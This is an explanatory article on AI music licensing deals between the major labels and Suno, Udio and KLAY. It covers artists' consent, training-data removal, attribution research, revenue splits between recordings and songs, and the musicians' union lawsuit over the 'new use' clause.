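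Paul Harris worked on "Dive into Me", a track by Alok and Khalid. His manager, Jimmy Hession, objected to B1's clause and won him the right to approve individual AI uses. But that right doesn't apply if Sony signs a blanket licence that gives an AI company "all or a significant portion" of its catalogue. AI companies and major labels are likely to want that kind of licence for training. Harris could probably stop Sony from licensing his track individually, but not as part of a deal like the ones the majors have been signing.

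### One singer's choices

This example is invented, because no artist has published a full account of the process. Nora signed to a major label in the United States in 2016. The label owns her masters and may include them in blanket licences, and her contract doesn't mention AI. Ten years later, the label licenses part of its catalogue to an AI start-up. The label's staff check who owns Nora's album, find no approval clause, and send the files. She may get an email about it, or she may never find out, since neither Warner nor Suno has published a list of the recordings used to train v6.

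A few months later the start-up wants to let fans use Nora's voice, and this time it needs her permission. She can refuse, or agree on conditions, such as that her voice not be used to sing about politics. Nash said artists were being offered "enormous control" over such limits and a significant share of the money, and that some would not want to be in the first wave. If a fan wants to remake one of her hits, her two co-writers may have to agree as well. In 2025 the Music Artists Coalition, an American artists' group, asked what happens if a song's writers or performers disagree, which the companies had not explained in their announcements.

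Suppose Nora says yes, dislikes what fans do with her voice, and changes her mind. Sanchez says an artist could "easily" have her voice removed and that the mechanisms already exist. The start-up would probably take her name off the menu and block requests for her, which it could do without changing the model's parameters.

Removing the album from the model would be much harder, because the album's influence is spread across the model's parameters. Even where a model has memorised parts of a song, as the Munich court found in Suno's case, there is no separate song file to delete. Nora's album would still influence the songs the model generates for other people, as it would have if she had refused the voice offer from the start.

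Some AI platforms ask musicians for a covenant not to sue, a promise not to take the company to court over specified uses of their music. The Trichordist's *The AI "License" That Isn't*, a checklist for musicians, warns that if this promise outlasts the licence, training that has already happened is "effectively locked in". The musician could then end the deal and still have no legal claim over the model. Hypebot's *How to Spot a "Covenant Not to Sue" Censorship Trap* (2026) calls such an agreement "a capitulation with a royalty attached". Outsiders don't know whether the majors' deals include these covenants.

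The checklist also expresses doubt that retraining would remove a musician's work. That doubt is reasonable if "retraining" means adjusting an existing model, since traces of the music could remain, but it is too pessimistic if the company builds a new model from random parameters without the recording. Suno says it left all of Universal's and Sony's data out of v6, so it can evidently leave out one singer's. But no company is likely to rebuild a model because Nora has changed her mind. At most, she could realistically hope to have her album left out of the next model, and she would need a contract giving her that right. None of the majors' announcements describes a way for artists to remove their music from a training set.

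### Should the labels ask anyway?

The labels' best practical argument against asking every artist is the cost. If a label wants to license 200,000 recordings and spends half an hour getting consent for each, the work takes 100,000 hours, or about 50 people working for a year. At $40 an hour, that adds $20 to the cost of each recording, so the label would lose money if the AI company paid only a few dollars per recording. Some performers will also be dead or hard to find, and the members of a band may no longer speak to each other.

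Asking each artist once would take much less time and money. If those 200,000 recordings came from 10,000 artists, spending half an hour on each artist would take 5,000 hours and cost about $1 a recording. The executive who called asking "impossible" was talking about asking "each time", but a label could instead keep a record of which artists are willing to have their music used in training. This wouldn't fully satisfy the groups behind the open letter, who want a separate request for each purpose. But a label that can write to its artists to tell them they are included can presumably use the same letter to ask whether they agree.

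How a label treats artists who don't reply probably matters more than the cost of asking them. Many artists will ignore an email about AI licensing or never see it. Their music will be used only if the label includes artists by default instead of requiring them to opt in. The default could therefore determine what happens to a large part of the catalogue, even if only a few artists have strong opinions.

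Labels also have a reason to move quickly. AI companies have been training on music without permission, and Kyncl argues that users who can't get what they want from a licensed service will go to an unlicensed one. If a label took two years to collect signatures, its artists might earn nothing from AI in the meantime and have no control over the models people were using.

The labels can also argue that artists have more bargaining power as a group. AI developers may prefer blanket access to whole catalogues, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Music Poses Legal Quandaries Around Transparency*, which makes a label's catalogue valuable. Hardly any single record is essential for training a model, so if each artist negotiated alone, Suno could sign the ones who asked for least and do without the rest. A label that represents thousands of artists can threaten to withhold a meaningful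 amount of music.

This serious argument works best when the negotiator answers to the people it represents. A label answers to its shareholders, and its interests can differ from its artists', especially if it receives shares in the AI company, as Warner reportedly did from Suno. The majors are also not insisting on all-or-nothing deals. Universal's source said it would not provide its whole catalogue, and Warner chose which music to give Suno. If a label can hold back recordings for its own reasons and still get a deal, it could probably hold back those of artists who object.

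Creators' groups also accuse the labels of inconsistency. Nash complained to Billboard that when AI companies trained on Universal's catalogue, "there was no consent sought" and they had not considered its artists' rights and interests. Annabella Coldrick, who runs Britain's Music Managers Forum, said managers were "simply requesting the same courtesy" from labels. A label can reply that it owns the recordings and that the law requires the owner's consent. That may be enough legally, but it is less persuasive from a company that invoked its artists when it objected to the training.

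The need for artists' consent can also influence how AI services are designed. Nash said Universal rejected services without a walled garden partly because it didn't expect to have "a very compelling pitch" when it asked artists to opt in. Artists therefore had some influence over Udio's design before Universal had asked them for anything. If Universal doesn't need their agreement for training, it has no similar reason to consider their views on it.

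BMG's deal with Suno suggests that it is possible to ask artists first. The August 2026 agreement covers recordings and songs by artists and songwriters who choose to participate (Music Business Worldwide's *5 things to know about Suno's BMG licensing deal* (2026)). According to MusicRadar's *AI's ties to major labels deepen as Suno strikes licensing deal*, BMG said that only those artists would have their music licensed to Suno, and that they would be paid for its use in training. BMG's German contract contained an "AI Right", so some of its contracts might have let it license music without asking, but it seems to have offered artists a choice. Believe's music is also reaching Suno only from "participating" artists and labels.

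BMG is much smaller than Universal, and it hasn't said how it asks people, what happens if they don't answer, or how many have agreed. Their choice also can't undo Suno's earlier training on BMG's music, which the deal only pays for. But Suno began adding BMG's music to its new models within four weeks of announcing the deal.

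## How is the money divided?

Under an AI licence, the AI company pays a label or publisher, which then decides which works earned the money. The musician's contract gives her a percentage of what her works earned, though that money may go toward paying off an old debt. The companies have promised that creators will share in the income, but they have published almost no figures for any of these steps.

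### What the AI companies pay

An AI company can compensate a label for past copying, pay it a licence fee, give it part of the company's subscription income, or give it shares in the company.

Music Business Worldwide reported that Universal listed the "compensatory" part of its Udio settlement separately from the new licences. Universal's artists "will be compensated by the legal settlement", according to Insurance Journal's *Universal Music Settles Lawsuit With AI Startup Udio* (2025), but the companies did not disclose the financial terms (Cheddar's *Universal Music and AI song generator Udio partner on new AI platform*). There is no obvious way to divide the money, because the labels' complaint listed only a sample of the recordings they thought Udio had copied. Universal could pay the artists on that list, everyone whose music Udio used, or its whole roster. A musicians' union is also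 suing for a share on behalf of session players.

It is equally unclear how licence fees are divided. Music Connection reports that Universal's artists and songwriters who opt in to Udio's new service will be paid for training as well as for outputs. But Universal may be able to license an album for training without asking the singer. If she then refuses to let fans remix it, she might be paid only for the training, or not at all. Suno's deal with Warner leaves a similar gap. Jack Brody told Axios that the partnership was about building new products together, and that it was wrong to think of it as "a deal about the data". An artist who stays out of those products may still have had music used to train Suno's v6.

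Suno has more than two million paying subscribers, and by February 2026 its annual recurring revenue (a yearly rate based on current subscriptions, not a year's actual earnings) had passed $300 million. Brody said Suno's agreements include revenue sharing with rights holders but wouldn't give the terms. Kyncl gave no percentage either in the staff note quoted by Axios.

If Suno paid 10% of that revenue to music owners, they would share $30 million a year. Warner took in about $1.86 billion in the three months to June 2026, so even if it received the whole $30 million, its annual revenue would rise by only about 0.4%. Kyncl nevertheless told investors in August that AI licences would "contribute materially" to growth in subscription streaming revenue from October 2026, and Warner's acting finance chief singled out Suno (Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music expects AI music deals to boost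 subscription streaming revenue* (2026)). Perhaps Warner gets much more than 10%, has a guaranteed minimum, or expects Suno to keep growing quickly. "Materially" may also mean less than it appears to, because Warner's total revenue was growing by 9% a year, and $30 million would be about a twentieth of that growth.

Music Business Worldwide reported that Warner also received equity in Suno, but neither company has confirmed this, so the size of any stake is unknown. Suno's valuation rose from $2.45 billion just before the Warner deal to $5.4 billion seven months later. Over that period, the value of a 1% stake would have risen from $24.5 million to $54 million, before dilution from the new shares Suno sold in June.

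This matters to artists because a label normally owes them a percentage of what their recordings earn, and a rise in Suno's share price isn't clearly earnings from any recording. If Suno offered Warner more equity in exchange for a smaller share of subscription revenue, Warner's shareholders could gain while its artists lost money. Warner could avoid that by promising to share the proceeds with artists when it sells its stake. The majors faced the same issue with their shares in Spotify.

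### Four ways to divide a pool

In a hypothetical example, a label receives $100,000 for a year's AI use of 10,000 recordings. One is a hit, with 1% of the catalogue's streams and 5% of the remixes that fans make with AI. Another is an obscure album track, with 0.001% of the streams and no remixes.

| Method | The hit earns | The album track earns |
|---|---|---|
| Market share, measured by streams | $1,000 | $1 |
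| Flat payment for each recording used in training | $10 | $10 |
| Payment when a user chooses the recording | $5,000 | Nothing |
| Attribution | Depends on its measured influence | Depends on its measured influence |

Dividing the money by market share is easiest, since the label already has the streaming figures. But this method pays more for popular songs, and a model may learn as much about drumming from a lesser-known album track as from a hit.

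A flat payment per recording is generous to obscure musicians, but also to anyone who has released hundreds of short, forgettable tracks. TuneCore, Believe's service for artists who release their own music, says members can earn from AI licensing "regardless of catalog size" (TuneCore). An artist with three songs would qualify under that description, but it doesn't indicate how much she would earn.

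Paying when a user chooses a recording suits Udio's planned app, Starstruck, because its users will always pick an artist and a song, and Udio can log those choices. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, tested whether such a log would be a reasonable basis for payment. Most of them work for Neutune, a Seoul company whose program, MixAudio, generates instrumental parts from recordings the user supplies, without a text prompt. The new part imitates the sound of one recording and can be fitted to the music of another.

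The researchers swapped one recording at a time and generated the part again. When they replaced the recording used as a model for the sound, the new part's timbre became more like the replacement's, with similarity rising from 0.63 to 0.89 on their measure. A part normally scores 0.92 against the recording it was modelled on. The harmony hardly changed. When they replaced the accompanying music, the harmony changed and the timbre stayed much the same. A company could therefore credit the owner of the model recording for the sound and the owners of the song in the accompanying music for the harmony. Kim and colleagues stress that this division comes from how their program behaves, not from copyright law.

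The log omits music that trained the model but no user selected. This is a minor drawback for a remixing app but a serious one for Suno, where a subscriber can type a mood and get a song without choosing any recording. If Suno wants to pay musicians according to their influence on a song, it needs attribution.

### Why attribution is hard

To attribute a generated song, engineers try to estimate how it would have differed if a particular recording had been missing from the training data. They could find out directly by retraining the model without that recording, but doing this for a million recordings would require a million training runs.

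As a shortcut, researchers calculate how the model's parameters would have to change to make it better at producing the training recording, and do the same for the generated song. If the two sets of changes point in a similar direction, training on the recording probably pushed the model towards that song, and the recording gets a high score.

How closely a recording resembles a generated song is a poor guide to its influence on that song, although resemblance would be simpler to check. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, cite earlier work which found that resemblance and influence match badly on average, although they agree on the most influential recordings. Some recordings that resembled a song had a negative influence on it.

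A few recordings also score near the top for almost every generated song. These tend to be outliers that the model predicts badly, so they produce unusually large changes in its parameters. If Suno paid by raw score, the owners of these recordings would collect part of the money from nearly every song, whatever genre the user had asked for.

Han and colleagues found such an effect in all four music models they tested, with every scoring method they tried. They trained the models further on 30,000 ten-second clips and split each clip's score into three parts. Suppose a clip scores 5 for one song, averages 3 across all the songs the model generated, and averages 4 across a group of songs with similar patterns of scores. Its "global" influence is 3, its "group" influence is 1, and the remaining 1 is specific to that song. They also removed high-scoring clips and retrained the models, and the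 results suggest each part measures a real effect.

A contract could pay a fee for a recording's influence on all of a model's output and a royalty for its influence on a particular song. The parties would still have to decide whether an unusual recording that affects every song should earn more than a good one that affects only a few, because measuring influence doesn't determine how much money it deserves.

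Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, worked out how accurate attribution would have to be before musicians should rely on it for their income. Their formula for the royalty rate is

royalty rate = informativeness ÷ risk aversion

Informativeness is how well the scores track a catalogue's true contribution, and it normally runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect measurement. Musicians who strongly prefer a steady income have higher risk aversion. When the scores are noisy, a royalty depends mostly on chance, and the musician is better off with a fixed fee.

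To measure informativeness, the researchers trained an audio model on the catalogues of 22 artists, then retrained it 22 times, leaving out a different artist each time. This showed each artist's actual effect on the model, which they compared with the estimates from two attribution methods. The two methods ranked the artists about equally well, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of roughly a thousand. At most one of the 22 catalogues, a set of 31 classical tracks, could be attributed precisely enough for a royalty to beat a fixed fee, and only if its owner was fairly tolerant of risk. For a typical catalogue, the formula gives a royalty of about 2% of the revenue attributed to it, compared with 50% if the measurement were perfect. Closing half the gap between current methods and perfect attribution would take a signal 25 to 40 times stronger relative to the noise.

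A major label's whole catalogue is much bigger than any of these and may be easier to attribute. Easier attribution would help Universal and Warner divide money between themselves, but each would still have to divide its share among thousands of artists.

Better measurement might not lead to royalties. In Zhang and colleagues' model, an AI company that cares only about profit always prefers a fixed fee to royalties, because musicians want extra money to accept an uncertain income. Labels that want attribution-based royalties will therefore probably have to insist on them.

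Warner seems to be betting that attribution will work. On 10 June 2026 it agreed to buy Sureel AI. According to Warner Music Group (2026), Sureel's technology creates "AI DNA" for each work by breaking it into parts and tracing how models use them. The following month the distributor Symphonic announced that its artists could license music through Sureel and earn according to each work's measurable contribution. Making Scene's *AI Training Royalties Are Coming* (2026) points out that the announcement gave no rate, payment schedule or audit procedure. The published research is a good reason to ask for test results before relying on such a system.

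Warner says Sureel will continue as a stand-alone business serving the whole industry, but an independent label that uses it will depend on measurements made by a competitor's subsidiary. Zhang and colleagues show that people who can alter their own scores may profit by doing so, even if the average stays the same. They recommend outside oversight. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) cautions that neither attribution scores nor input logs fully establish what creators are entitled to.

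### How much goes to the song?

Streaming services pay more than three times as much for recordings as for songs. Songwriters and independent publishers don't want AI companies to copy that arrangement. The IMPF, which represents independent publishers worldwide, has urged its members to refuse any AI licence that gives songwriters and publishers less than half of the money.

Music publishers got part of what they wanted on 10 June 2026, when the National Music Publishers' Association (NMPA) announced an agreement with Udio that values songs and recordings equally for AI training. The NMPA's president, David Israelite, called it the first industry-wide licence with a major AI music company. Member publishers could join the template agreement from 15 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Music publishers strike AI licensing deals with Udio and KLAY*. The NMPA also had an agreement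 in principle with KLAY, due to open to members later that summer.

Israelite argues that songs are at least as important as recordings in training. This seems hard to prove, since the model processes both whenever it processes a record. The publishers' stronger argument may be that Section 114(b) doesn't apply to songs, so an AI company faces more legal risk from publishers than from labels once its model is running.

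But the equal split may cover only part of the money. Israelite did not say whether songs would also get half of what Udio pays for outputs, according to a *Billboard* report republished by NMPA (2026). Udio uses music when it trains a model, when the model reworks a song, and when someone streams the result. Complete Music Update's *NMPA unveils AI licensing deals with Udio and Klay* (2026) notes that nobody has explained how Udio's payments will be divided among these uses. If Udio assigned 10% of the money to training and paid out the rest at streaming rates, an equal split of the training money would make little difference to a songwriter.

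In another invented example, an AI company pays $100 for one record. The artist gets 20% of the recording's income under her contract, and the songwriter gets 75% of the song's income.

| | Recordings get three times as much | Equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Recording's share | $75 | $50 |
| Artist receives | $15 | $10 |
| Label keeps | $60 | $40 |
| Song's share | $25 | $50 |
| Songwriter receives | $18.75 | $37.50 |
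| Publisher keeps | $6.25 | $12.50 |

The equal split doubles the songwriter's income and cuts the artist's by a third. An artist who performs other people's songs therefore earns less, but one who wrote the song herself earns $47.50 instead of $33.75.

A major that owns both the label and the publisher keeps $66.25 under the streaming-style split but only $52.50 under the equal one, because it passes on a much larger share of song income than of recording income. If an outside publisher controls the song, the major keeps $60 under the streaming-style split and $40 under the equal one. Real contracts vary, but the majors generally have a financial reason to resist an equal split. It isn't known how their agreements with Udio and KLAY divide the money between recordings and songs.

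### What reaches the artist

The artist in the example may not receive her $15. Labels usually pay an advance and recording costs, then keep the artist's royalties until they have recovered the money, a process called recoupment. If she still owes $40,000, the label keeps the full $75 and reduces her debt to $39,985. She receives cash only if her royalties clear the balance, which for many artists never happens. A songwriter who has taken an advance from a publisher can be in the same position.

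It isn't clear whether the labels will treat AI income this way. After Universal settled with Udio, the Music Artists Coalition asked whether Universal would distribute the settlement money to artists or apply it to their unrecouped balances (Music Business Worldwide's *UMG's Udio deal prompts questions from Irving Azoff*). Manatt raised the same issue about continuing income from AI services, and asked when labels would report that income to artists and how an audit would work.

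There is a reasonable case for treating licence income and settlement money differently. Licence income resembles the other royalties from which an artist agreed to repay her advance, while a settlement compensates for copying that neither she nor the label allowed. If the label applies her share of a settlement to her unpaid advance, it keeps all the cash from a claim based partly on harm to her. The label can answer that it owned the recording, paid for the lawsuit and would have borne the cost of losing. Her contract may settle the matter, but if it gives her a percentage of income from her recordings, it may not specify how to divide a lump sum paid for thousands of recordings at once.

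None of the majors appears to have published a policy on sharing AI settlement money, and by early December 2026 there were no public reports of any artist or songwriter being paid from the 2025 deals. Some may have been paid without announcing it. Timing could explain the lack of reports for Suno's new models, which came out on 9 September, because labels commonly send royalty statements only every three or six months. Timing is a weaker explanation for Universal's settlement with Udio, which was more than a year old by December.

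## Are session musicians owed a share?

Session musicians play on other people's recordings for a fee and usually have no royalty contract, so a label could share its AI income with every featured artist and still pay session musicians nothing. But many do have a union contract. On 5 June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), which represents tens of thousands of players in North America, sued Universal and Warner in federal court in New York. The union says the labels broke that contract by licensing recordings its members played on to Udio and, in Warner's case, Suno, without paying the players or telling the union which recordings were involved.

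Sony is not a defendant, since it has not settled with either start-up. The union's complaint also leaves out the KLAY licences, although the same argument seems to apply to them.

### What a session player earns

The American Federation of Musicians negotiates session musicians' contract with the major labels, the Sound Recording Labor Agreement. According to the union's *SRLA Musician Packet* (2026), the agreement covers instrumentalists, arrangers, copyists and anyone who makes a computer or synthesiser play music for a record.

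A player receives at least a minimum wage for the session and later a share of the Special Payments Fund, which the labels finance from physical sales and digital uses of records. The fund pays players whether or not the record is a hit, and it distributed over $11 million in 2023, according to AFM Local 655's *Membership Benefits*.

Session musicians can also earn more when somebody reuses their work. Under the American Federation of Musicians' *Sound Recording Labor Agreement* (2017), if a singer performs live with a backing track taken from a record, each musician who is on the track but not on stage gets $170 a show plus a pension contribution. The alternative is a lump sum of $5,000 for six months of touring or $9,000 for a year.

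Article 21(a), the "new use" clause, applies when a label uses a record "for a purpose not covered by this Agreement". The label must then pay the musicians what they would have earned if they had made the recording for that purpose. The clause covers records made under the union's agreements since January 1954.

Suppose a guitarist played on an album track in 1998 and the label now licenses it for a car advertisement. The American Federation of Musicians has a separate agreement for advertisements, with its own wages. According to the union's *New Use Agreements*, the label must pay her as if she had come in to record an advertisement. Local 655 describes a band whose players received new use money from Burger King advertisements and the film *Forrest Gump*. Some got nearly five figures, twenty years after the recording.

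For some uses, including video games, the two sides have replaced these session payments with a percentage of the label's licence income. They have never agreed a rate for AI training.

### Can a label owe a payment that has no rate?

The American Federation of Musicians' *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026) argues that licensing a recording to train a model is a new use because the labor agreement doesn't cover generative AI, so the label has to pay the musicians and notify the union.

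In a letter to Judge Edgardo Ramos on 10 July, Warner Music Group (2026) quoted the first step of that argument as an admission. But the union has to show that the agreement doesn't cover AI, because the new use clause applies only to purposes outside the agreement. Warner also pointed out that Suno and Udio didn't exist when the parties signed the current agreement in March 2023, which is a weak objection to a clause about uses the agreement doesn't cover. The union says that in 1999 the labels promised to pay the musicians in return for the freedom to reuse recordings for purposes nobody yet knew about, according to Complete Music Update's *AFM insists ‘new use’ clause in its musicians agreement applies to AI* (2026).

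The labels' better argument is about the amount. Article 21(a) ties the payment to "the AFM agreement that would then be effective" for the new purpose rather than setting a rate, and no such agreement exists for AI training. Universal's lawyers wrote that a payment measured by a non-existent agreement "is no payment at all", as Music Business Worldwide's *UMG asks court to dismiss US musicians’ union lawsuit* reports. At a hearing on 21 July, the union's lawyer, Eyad Asad, conceded that neither the labor agreement nor any other union agreement sets a rate for AI.

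That concession weakens the union's case, since the clause is hard to apply without a second agreement. But the labels' reading oddly implies that they would owe musicians for familiar uses such as advertisements and nothing for a use so new that nobody had negotiated a price. Under the clause, the company "shall pay", and the listed exceptions cover uses with their own payment terms, such as video games, not uses that lack a rate.

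If Ramos accepts the union's reading, someone still has to decide how much the players are owed. Suppose, hypothetically, that five session players performed on a recording, the session rate is $400 each, and the label received $10 for letting an AI company train on the recording. Paying session wages would cost the label $2,000, or 200 times its licence income. If the players shared 5% of that income, each would get ten cents. The contract doesn't specify which method to use, and that choice matters far more than any other detail.

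American courts sometimes supply a reasonable price when a commercial contract lacks one, but Warner cites several decisions to argue that a court may not write the terms of a union agreement. This is probably the labels' strongest legal point after the wording itself. The union replies that it wants Ramos to enforce a promise the labels have already made. That reply is fair on the duty to pay but harder to defend on the amount.

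### The union's search for an existing rate

The union has offered two ways around the problem. One is to apply the agreement's sampling provisions, which cover encoding part of a recording into a computer for use in another song. The union argues in its brief of 4 September, quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files opposition to Universal and Warner motions to dismiss*, that these provisions provide a rate for at least some of what the AI companies do.

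Training involves copying recordings onto computers, but a model doesn't normally play them back. The payment rate for sampling might suit the Remix mode in Udio's planned app, Starstruck, if the altered version keeps some of the original audio. It is a poor fit for Suno's v6, which mostly makes new songs.

The union also argues that people may stream AI songs or put them in films, and that it has agreements covering both uses. But a generated song usually contains none of the guitarist's playing, so it isn't clear why a rate for using her recording would apply. The complaint also alleges, citing the labels' own complaint against Udio, that Udio lets people market their songs on services like Spotify. Udio ended downloads in October 2025, however. Suno still allows downloads, but that helps the union only against Warner.

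Neither argument has to succeed for the case to continue. The labels have asked Ramos to dismiss it before either side gathers evidence. The union says that at this stage it only needs to show that its reading of the clause is plausible. If the wording is ambiguous, he would normally let the case proceed and look at how the parties have applied the clause.

Past practice can be read either way. Warner's lawyer told the hearing that the video game terms began with a dispute over whether any existing union agreement applied, which the two sides settled through bargaining. The labels can say that they and the union handle new media this way. The union says it shows that both sides considered the scope of the existing terms unsettled until they negotiated a rate. The 2017 agreement also lists an "AFM Release on Videogame New Use", which suggests that the union gave up older claims in the deal.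 If a use without an agreed rate could never create a debt, the union would have had little to give up.

Ramos asked hard questions of both sides. He asked the labels why they shouldn't pay the music's "authors" when they were presumably benefiting from the licences. He also compared the dispute to sampling in rap, which unions, artists and labels eventually settled by negotiation, and asked why AI was any different. "Authors" may be generous to the union, because session players generally don't own the copyright in the recordings. As Warner notes, any right they have to payment must come from a contract.

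Warner also argues that the musicians have no standing to sue, because they have no contractual right to payment and so have lost nothing. This argument is circular, because the case is about whether they have that right.

### The duty to tell the union

Article 21(a) also requires labels to notify the union of new uses. The agreement comes with a form for listing the artists on the recording, the recording date, the intended use, and any company receiving a licence. The union says neither Universal nor Warner has supplied any of this for Suno or Udio.

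Warner argues that a label must give notice only "in order to effect" a new use for which another union agreement sets a rate. Under a broader reading, it says, labels would have to report every licence they grant. But the title of the form in the 2017 agreement refers to "any new use of or transfers of the right to use" sound recordings, which suggests a broad duty.

The claim for notice looks stronger than the claim for money because Ramos could order the labels to hand over a list without setting a price. Universal may also have strengthened it by accident. At the hearing, Ramos summarised the company's position as that the agreement requires it to meet the union or the artists and work out how they will benefit from the new use, and Universal's lawyer, Orin Snyder, replied, "Exactly." Warner's letter had not gone that far. If Universal has to negotiate over a new use, the union needs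 to know that the use has happened and which recordings it involves.

Warner objects that the union makes its main allegations "on information and belief" and doesn't identify any musician who is owed a particular sum. The union could hardly identify one without notice of which recordings the labels licensed.

### What the labels said in 2024

The union cites the labels' own 2024 lawsuits against Suno and Udio in its argument. In those complaints, the labels accused the two companies of "replacing the work of human artists with massive quantities of AI created sounds" and warned that generated music could overrun the market for human recordings. The union argues that the labels now allow the same companies to do this, and that the labels are keeping the session musicians' share of the proceeds.

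This is fair as criticism. Session players face much the same danger whether or not a model is licensed, because a producer who can generate a string part has less reason to hire a violinist. A licence that pays the label doesn't help the violinist unless the label passes on some of the money.

The union's use of the labels' 2024 complaints is weaker as a legal argument. The labels were objecting to copying without permission, and they can say that licences solved that problem. None of the passages the union quotes interprets the new use clause. The passages support the claim that training is a commercial use of musicians' performances, but the labels can accept that claim and still make their main defence.

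The union also cites the labels' later publicity, in which Universal spoke of doing right by its "artists and songwriters" and Warner called the Suno deal a victory for the creative community. Universal's phrase doesn't obviously include session players. Complete Music Update reported in July that people in the industry assumed the majors would offer session players no payment for AI uses.

### The contract talks

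The labor agreement expired on 31 January 2026, and the parties extended its pay rates to 31 July, according to the Toronto Musicians' Association's *Sound Recording Labor Agreement*. The union opened talks on a replacement in early March with a rally and the slogan "If A.I. learns, we should earn!" Its aims include consent, payment and credit when AI companies use musicians' work. The expiry shouldn't defeat the union's claim over the disputed licences, because they predate it.

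Warner's lawyer said the two sides had exchanged proposals on AI pay by the July hearing. They were still negotiating in early September and had not announced a new agreement.

Warner accuses the union of using the lawsuit to put "a judicial thumb on the negotiation scales". That may well be one of the union's aims, but it doesn't make its legal claim wrong. The union told Ramos that it had to go to court because the labor agreement has no arbitration procedure. It also has reason not to rely on the talks alone. A new agreement might set a rate only for future licences, and until there is one, the labels can collect money from the existing licences without paying session players.

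SAG-AFTRA, the singers' union, has already negotiated some AI terms with record companies. Its *A.I. for Sound Recordings* (2025) explains that a label needs an artist's consent before it releases a recording with a digital replica of her voice. The consent must be in a separate document with reasonably specific details of the intended use. These terms show that record companies will bargain over AI, but the protection is for recognisable voices. A bass player whose work helped train a model would need a different kind of protection, because listeners are unlikely to recognise her in the model's output.

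### What discovery could reveal

On 5 August, Universal asked Ramos to dismiss the case, and Warner's labels did the same on 14 August. He was still considering their motions in mid-September (Houghton, 2026, *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts*), and there seem to have been no reports of a ruling since.

Ramos has paused discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents. If he lets the case continue, the union will probably ask for the licences and a list of the recordings they cover. It could then compare the list with its members' session records to learn how many players are affected. The complaint alleges that the licences cover "thousands" of recordings made under the labor agreement, but the union is guessing from public statements and other lawsuits.

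The documents could also show how the labels divided the money between past copying and future use. Warner argues that no union agreement entitles musicians to part of a legal settlement. This is a reasonable defence if the money only compensates for what Suno and Udio did without permission, because the new use clause covers uses by the label. But the union believes that the labels also licensed the earlier training retroactively. If the contracts do that, the label has approved the use and taken money for it, which looks much more like licensing a track for an advertisement.

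Discovery might clarify which companies signed the AI deals. Warner's parent company announced the deals with Suno and Udio, but it told Ramos that it owns no copyrights and has no license with either start-up. The union has since replaced the parent company in the lawsuit with Warner Records and Atlantic, the two Warner labels that signed the labor agreement.

The public might not see much of this. Warner has called the licence terms sensitive, and the judge could allow only the lawyers to see them. The parties could also settle before they exchange any documents.

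On 27 July the union also filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that handles complaints about unfair treatment of unions. The charge accuses Warner, Universal and Sony companies, among others, of refusing to provide information, according to the NLRB's *Warner Records, Inc., Atlantic Recording Corp., Sony Music Entertainment, UMG Recordings, Inc* (2026). The public listing doesn't specify what information, so it is unclear whether the charge concerns AI. If it does, the union could learn which recordings the labels licensed even if Ramos dismisses the union's lawsuit.

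## How did artists and songwriters respond?

Musicians aimed their early protests about AI music at technology companies and governments. After Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, organisations of artists, songwriters and managers began asking the labels, as they had asked AI companies, to get musicians' permission, pay them and give them information. They also kept criticising Suno. Some musicians welcome the deals or already use AI music programs. Most public statements come from organisations and don't show what artists in general think.

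### Before the settlements

In April 2024, more than 200 artists signed an open letter from the Artist Rights Alliance, an American artists' group. The signatories included Nicki Minaj, Smokey Robinson and the estate of Bob Marley, according to Fortune (2024). They asked digital music services to pledge not to develop or use AI that would "undermine or replace the human artistry of songwriters and artists" or deny them fair pay, RTTNews reported. The major labels were making similar complaints to AI companies that spring.

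British musicians mainly fought their own government's plan to let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. In February 2025, more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush, released *Is This What We Want?*, an album of near-silent recordings of empty studios. That May, more than 400 British artists, including Paul McCartney, Elton John and Dua Lipa, signed a letter to the prime minister, according to the law firm Bird & Bird. Only 3% of the more than 10,000 people and organisations that answered a government consultation supported the opt-out plan (Briefly's *Boost for artists in AI copyright battle*), and ministers dropped it as their preferred option.

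These musicians had campaigned against a rule that treats silence as consent. Labels later applied a similar rule to them by including artists in AI deals by default, although the labels had a better claim to the recordings than an AI company did.

In July 2023, the Council of Music Makers, an alliance of five British organisations, asked the major labels how they would handle AI licensing. More than two years later it said its questions "remain unanswered", Complete Music Update reported.

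### Reactions to the Universal and Udio deal

The Music Artists Coalition, an American non-profit that represents music creators, responded the day after Universal announced the deal. Its founder, the manager Irving Azoff, said that everyone talks about partnership, "but artists end up on the sidelines with scraps". Music Business Worldwide reported that Jordan Bromley, a board member who leads the entertainment practice at the law firm Manatt, was "cautiously optimistic but insistent on details".

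The coalition wanted artists to control whether their work trained a model, receive a meaningful share of the revenue, and see how the deals worked (Complete Music Update). It didn't ask Universal to abandon the deal, but it did ask what percentage would go to artists, labels and AI companies. Universal has not published an answer.

Ed Newton-Rex, who had organised the silent album, was much more enthusiastic. He runs Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies AI companies which license their training data, and he called the settlement "a huge win" for the music industry. He liked that Udio would pay for training data, keep generated songs on its own service and seek artists' permission. However, Universal had not promised to ask artists about training.

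The Copyright Alliance also praised the settlement, calling it a win for "everyone in the copyright community". The group says it represents more than two million individual creators and 15,000 organisations across all kinds of copyright work (Copyright Alliance, 2025). If an AI company paid for music it had copied, that would help such a broad group in other disputes, even if Universal's singers got a poor share of the money.

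The Council of Music Makers represents songwriters, featured artists, session players, producers and managers through its member bodies. It quoted Universal's claim that the Udio deal showed a commitment to "do what's right by our artists and songwriters", and told the company to live up to it. The Council's *Action Required* demands that labels get explicit consent before including anyone's recordings or songs in an AI licence, for training as well as output. It also calls for creators to share in "all AI income, including lump sum payments, equity and legal settlements".

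Music Creators North America, a coalition of songwriters' and composers' organisations in the United States and Canada, objected to praise for the deals. It worried that "blind endorsements" would end public discussion while songwriters could still influence the terms. It refused to rely on promises about opt-in "until seeing the entirety of the deal in writing", and said music companies' oral assurances had proved inaccurate before. It wants the industry to agree on standards for disclosing full details of AI licences and settlements, according to Complete Music Update.

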